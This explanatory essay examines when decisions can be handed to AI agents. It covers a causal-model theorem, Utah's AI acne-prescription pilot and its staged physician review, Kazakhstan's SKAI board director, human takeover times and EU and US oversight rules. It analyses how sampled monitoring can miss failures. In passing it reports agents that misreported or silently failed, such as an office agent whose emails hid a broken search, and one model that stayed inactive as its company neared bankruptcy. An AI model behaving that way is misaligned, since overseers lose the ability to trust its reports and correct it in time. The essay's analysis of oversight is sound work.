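Suppose the shop sells more on days when the café next door is full. The café may be sending customers to the shop, or workers from the factory across the road may be visiting both. Two agents that believe different explanations will order the same stock every morning and look equally skilled. Then the café closes for repairs. The shop should order less if the café was sending it customers, but not if the factory was. If the agents could see only the café and their own sales, their results before the closure could not have shown which of them was right.

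Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied an agent that is told exactly what has changed and then makes a decision. The agent's regret is how much less its decision earns, on average, than the best possible decision. A causal model is a map of which things affect which, and how strongly. They proved that if the agent's regret is zero under every change in a very broad class, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the true causal model of everything that affects its results. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow roughly in proportion to the regret. They also proved the reverse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to make good decisions after such changes.

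The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision switches. For example, say the shop can order 100 units or 60. Ordering 100 earns $50 more if demand is high and $30 less if demand is low, so it is the better choice when the chance of high demand is above 3/8. With the café open, that chance is 90%. The agent is then told that the café will close tomorrow with probability q, and q is raised step by step. If a closed café cuts the chance of high demand to 10%, the best order switches to 60 units when q passes 0.66. If a closed café cuts it only to 30%, the best order switches when q passes 0.875. An agent that always switches at the right point must therefore have the right estimate of the café's effect. Repeating this with changes to every other variable recovers the whole causal model.

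The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent knows what has changed. Detecting an unannounced change is harder, so an agent that can do that needs at least as much causal knowledge.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the conditions that determine its result. This fits a small shop whose orders don't influence demand. It doesn't fit a lender whose borrowing affects its later options, or a crowd of traders who move the price. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases but haven't proved it.
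- The best decision depends on conditions. Where one action is best throughout, an agent can succeed without understanding anything. The winning rule in CEO-Bench came close to this, because steady product development suited a market in which customers' demands only ever rose.

An agent with a wrong causal model must therefore do badly under at least one change in the class. The theorem doesn't identify that change or its probability, and it doesn't show that language models lack good causal models, which they may have learned from reading about many closures and crashes. But an agent can succeed in one regime with a wrong causal model, so that success doesn't show that it will succeed in another. Better evidence would come from testing the agent under many changes, including some that make previously successful strategies fail.

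An agent can know what has changed without knowing the consequences. In Singh and colleagues' altered computer tasks, some of the loss remained even when agents knew exactly what had changed. The theorem concerns that remaining difficulty, working out what a known change means for the decision.

In Richens and Everitt's medical example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and has to judge their risks without experimenting on them. To do this, even a doctor with a good record on the old ward has to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

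### Utah's acne prescriptions

In Utah, an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne creams to adults without a doctor's visit, in a pilot that ends on 5 October 2027. The system is much more restricted than an agent running a company. It examines photos of the patient's face and their answers to set questions, then picks from a list of approved treatments.

Doctors check less as Utah's pilot goes on. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily after they are issued. After that, physicians review only a sample each week. The company has a financial reason to move through these stages, because a subscription starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah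 approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026) can't pay for much of a doctor's time.

The state's account is stricter about the first stage but looser about the later ones. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move on only after the system has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that blocks the automatic route, such as when a patient is pregnant or has severe acne. Later reviews are weekly and then monthly, and the monthly ones cover at least 10% of prescriptions.

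These conditions require a certain number of patients, but don't require the system to have worked in varied circumstances. If 100 patients sign up in the same month, they all belong to one regime. The state has fixed a similar weakness in an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines.

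A sample may be too small to reveal a moderate change quickly. Nolla reports that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. Suppose they normally disagree with 4%, and a sudden change raises this to 10%. If the system issues 200 prescriptions a month and physicians check a tenth of them, the expected number of disagreements rises only from 0.8 to 2 a month.

| Prescriptions checked per month | Disagreements that trigger an alarm | False alarms, share of normal months | Chance of detection in the first month: 10% disagreement | Chance of detection in the first month: 30% disagreement |
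|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 4% | 32% | 96% |
| 200 | 14 | 3% | 94% | Almost 100% |

The sample would therefore catch a severe failure within a month but would typically take about three months to catch the milder one.

Some changes could mislead the physicians as well. Suppose a phone update makes cameras smooth the skin in photos. Acne would look milder to both the AI and a doctor reviewing the same photo, so they would keep agreeing. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to compare the disagreement between AI and doctors with the disagreement among doctors. This is a useful baseline, but it would miss this problem too. The main warning signs would be complaints and patients who don't get better. The company has to report complaints, but a follow-up photo in good light or an occasional in-person visit would reveal the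 problem sooner.

Utah has a clear plan for returning control to physicians. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* also asks applicants how they would return to an earlier stage if performance declined. That depends on someone noticing the decline. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, although outside auditors also check its decision logs.

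Acne creams are still a sensible place to start. A wrong cream rarely does lasting harm, patients can reach a doctor at any hour, and nobody is in danger if the system stops for a week. Doctronic's pilot is riskier because it covers long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's report on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no serious safety incidents so far, but outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to misuse the system. A clean record rules out only fairly common harms, since a true rate of 1 in 100 would still be plausible after 250 prescriptions without a serious incident.

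### Kazakhstan's voting director

In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, presented an AI system called SKAI as an independent member of its board. SKAI can vote on the fund's strategic and financial decisions, as Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* It runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, according to *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan).

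SKAI has little formal power. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists seven people ahead of it. If they are the only other members and everyone votes yes or no, SKAI could turn a 4–3 vote into a 4–4 tie, but it could never reverse a majority by itself. Its advice might matter more than its vote if the other directors come to rely on it.

A regime change would be harder for SKAI to detect than for Utah's system. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyzes regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other accumulated documents. Those decisions show what directors did in past crises, but SKAI would also need information about the outcomes. It could even rely too heavily on old decisions, like the bus model that followed its original records instead of new advice. And if SKAI's information about the present comes mainly from board papers, it will miss any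 change that the people who write them have missed.

Feedback is also slow, because a large investment may take years to succeed or fail, whereas a physician can check a prescription the same day. It is unclear who checks SKAI's votes or what would lead the fund to suspend them. One test would be to give SKAI board papers about an invented crisis, such as a collapse in oil prices together with a closed export route, and compare its advice with that of experienced directors. Papers from a real crisis would be less useful, because the model may have been trained on accounts of how that crisis ended.

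### Whether people can take over in time

A plan to hand control back to people works only if they can notice the problem, understand it and act before the damage becomes permanent. The time available varies widely and can be less than an hour. In the 2010 Flash Crash, the market fell and largely recovered in about half an hour. In August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software update. Its staff were at work and tried to fix the problem, but one of their attempts made it worse. Knight's software was conventional, but a person taking over from a fast trading agent would have just as little time.

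More time doesn't help if people notice too late. In the earlier example of a lender that can make one funding request at a time, a person who took control six months before the cash ran out would usually fail, while one who took control 18 months before would usually succeed. Even a skilled finance chief would inherit the agent's empty reserve. A handover rule for such a company should therefore depend on how many months its cash will last, rather than on whether it has missed a payment.

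Some evidence suggests that people can easily miss a problem. One cryptocurrency agent kept citing a deleted strategy for weeks, and the emails from one office agent gave no sign that its search for free slots had stopped working. Organizations may also lack the means to step in. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks had no kill switch for their AI models or no procedure for reporting failures.

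A person who has to review every decision can also stop paying attention. If an agent is right 96% of the time, a reviewer sees 24 good decisions for every bad one and may start approving automatically. An operator could measure this by occasionally inserting a mistake and checking whether the reviewer catches it. Reviewers need practice at making the decisions themselves, which the Utah physicians presumably get from their other patients. A company that hands all its purchasing to an agent may have nobody left who knows how to do it.

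Stopping the agent isn't always safe either. If the acne system stops, patients wait for a doctor. If a lender's finance agent stops, the company moves closer to bankruptcy, much as GPT-5.4's company did while the model took no action month after month. If a trading agent stops with large leveraged positions open, its owner is still exposed to losses, but nobody is managing the positions. In these cases, operators need an off switch and either a person or a simple, tested rule ready to take over.

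High-stakes decisions are easiest to delegate when mistakes show up quickly, the organization could recover from the worst one, and someone has enough time to take over. If one of these conditions is missing, the agent can still prepare the decision for a person to make. For example, a lender could let an agent forecast its cash and draft funding requests while a person decides each month whether to raise money.

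### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires for systems it classes as high-risk. The people in charge must be able to monitor such a system, detect anomalies, override its output and halt it "in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to take over, or specifically require testing under changed conditions.

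These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. The new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

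Annex III of the EU AI Act includes hiring, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The annex doesn't include trading shares, ordering inventory or managing a company's cash. A lender's agent would therefore probably count as high-risk if it decided which people get loans, but not if it decided when the lender itself should borrow, even though the second decision could bankrupt the lender.

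US bank regulators have left a similar gap. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. The new version, announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to the OCC, they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

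The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks that use AI agents still have to meet the general requirements for managing risk. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on how banks use such systems.

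Authorities are also worried about many agents acting at once. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England said in mid-2026 that autonomous AI agents might set off a market collapse. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether they might all trade the same way. A bank or broker can't find this out by testing only its own agent, because it depends on what other firms' agents do.
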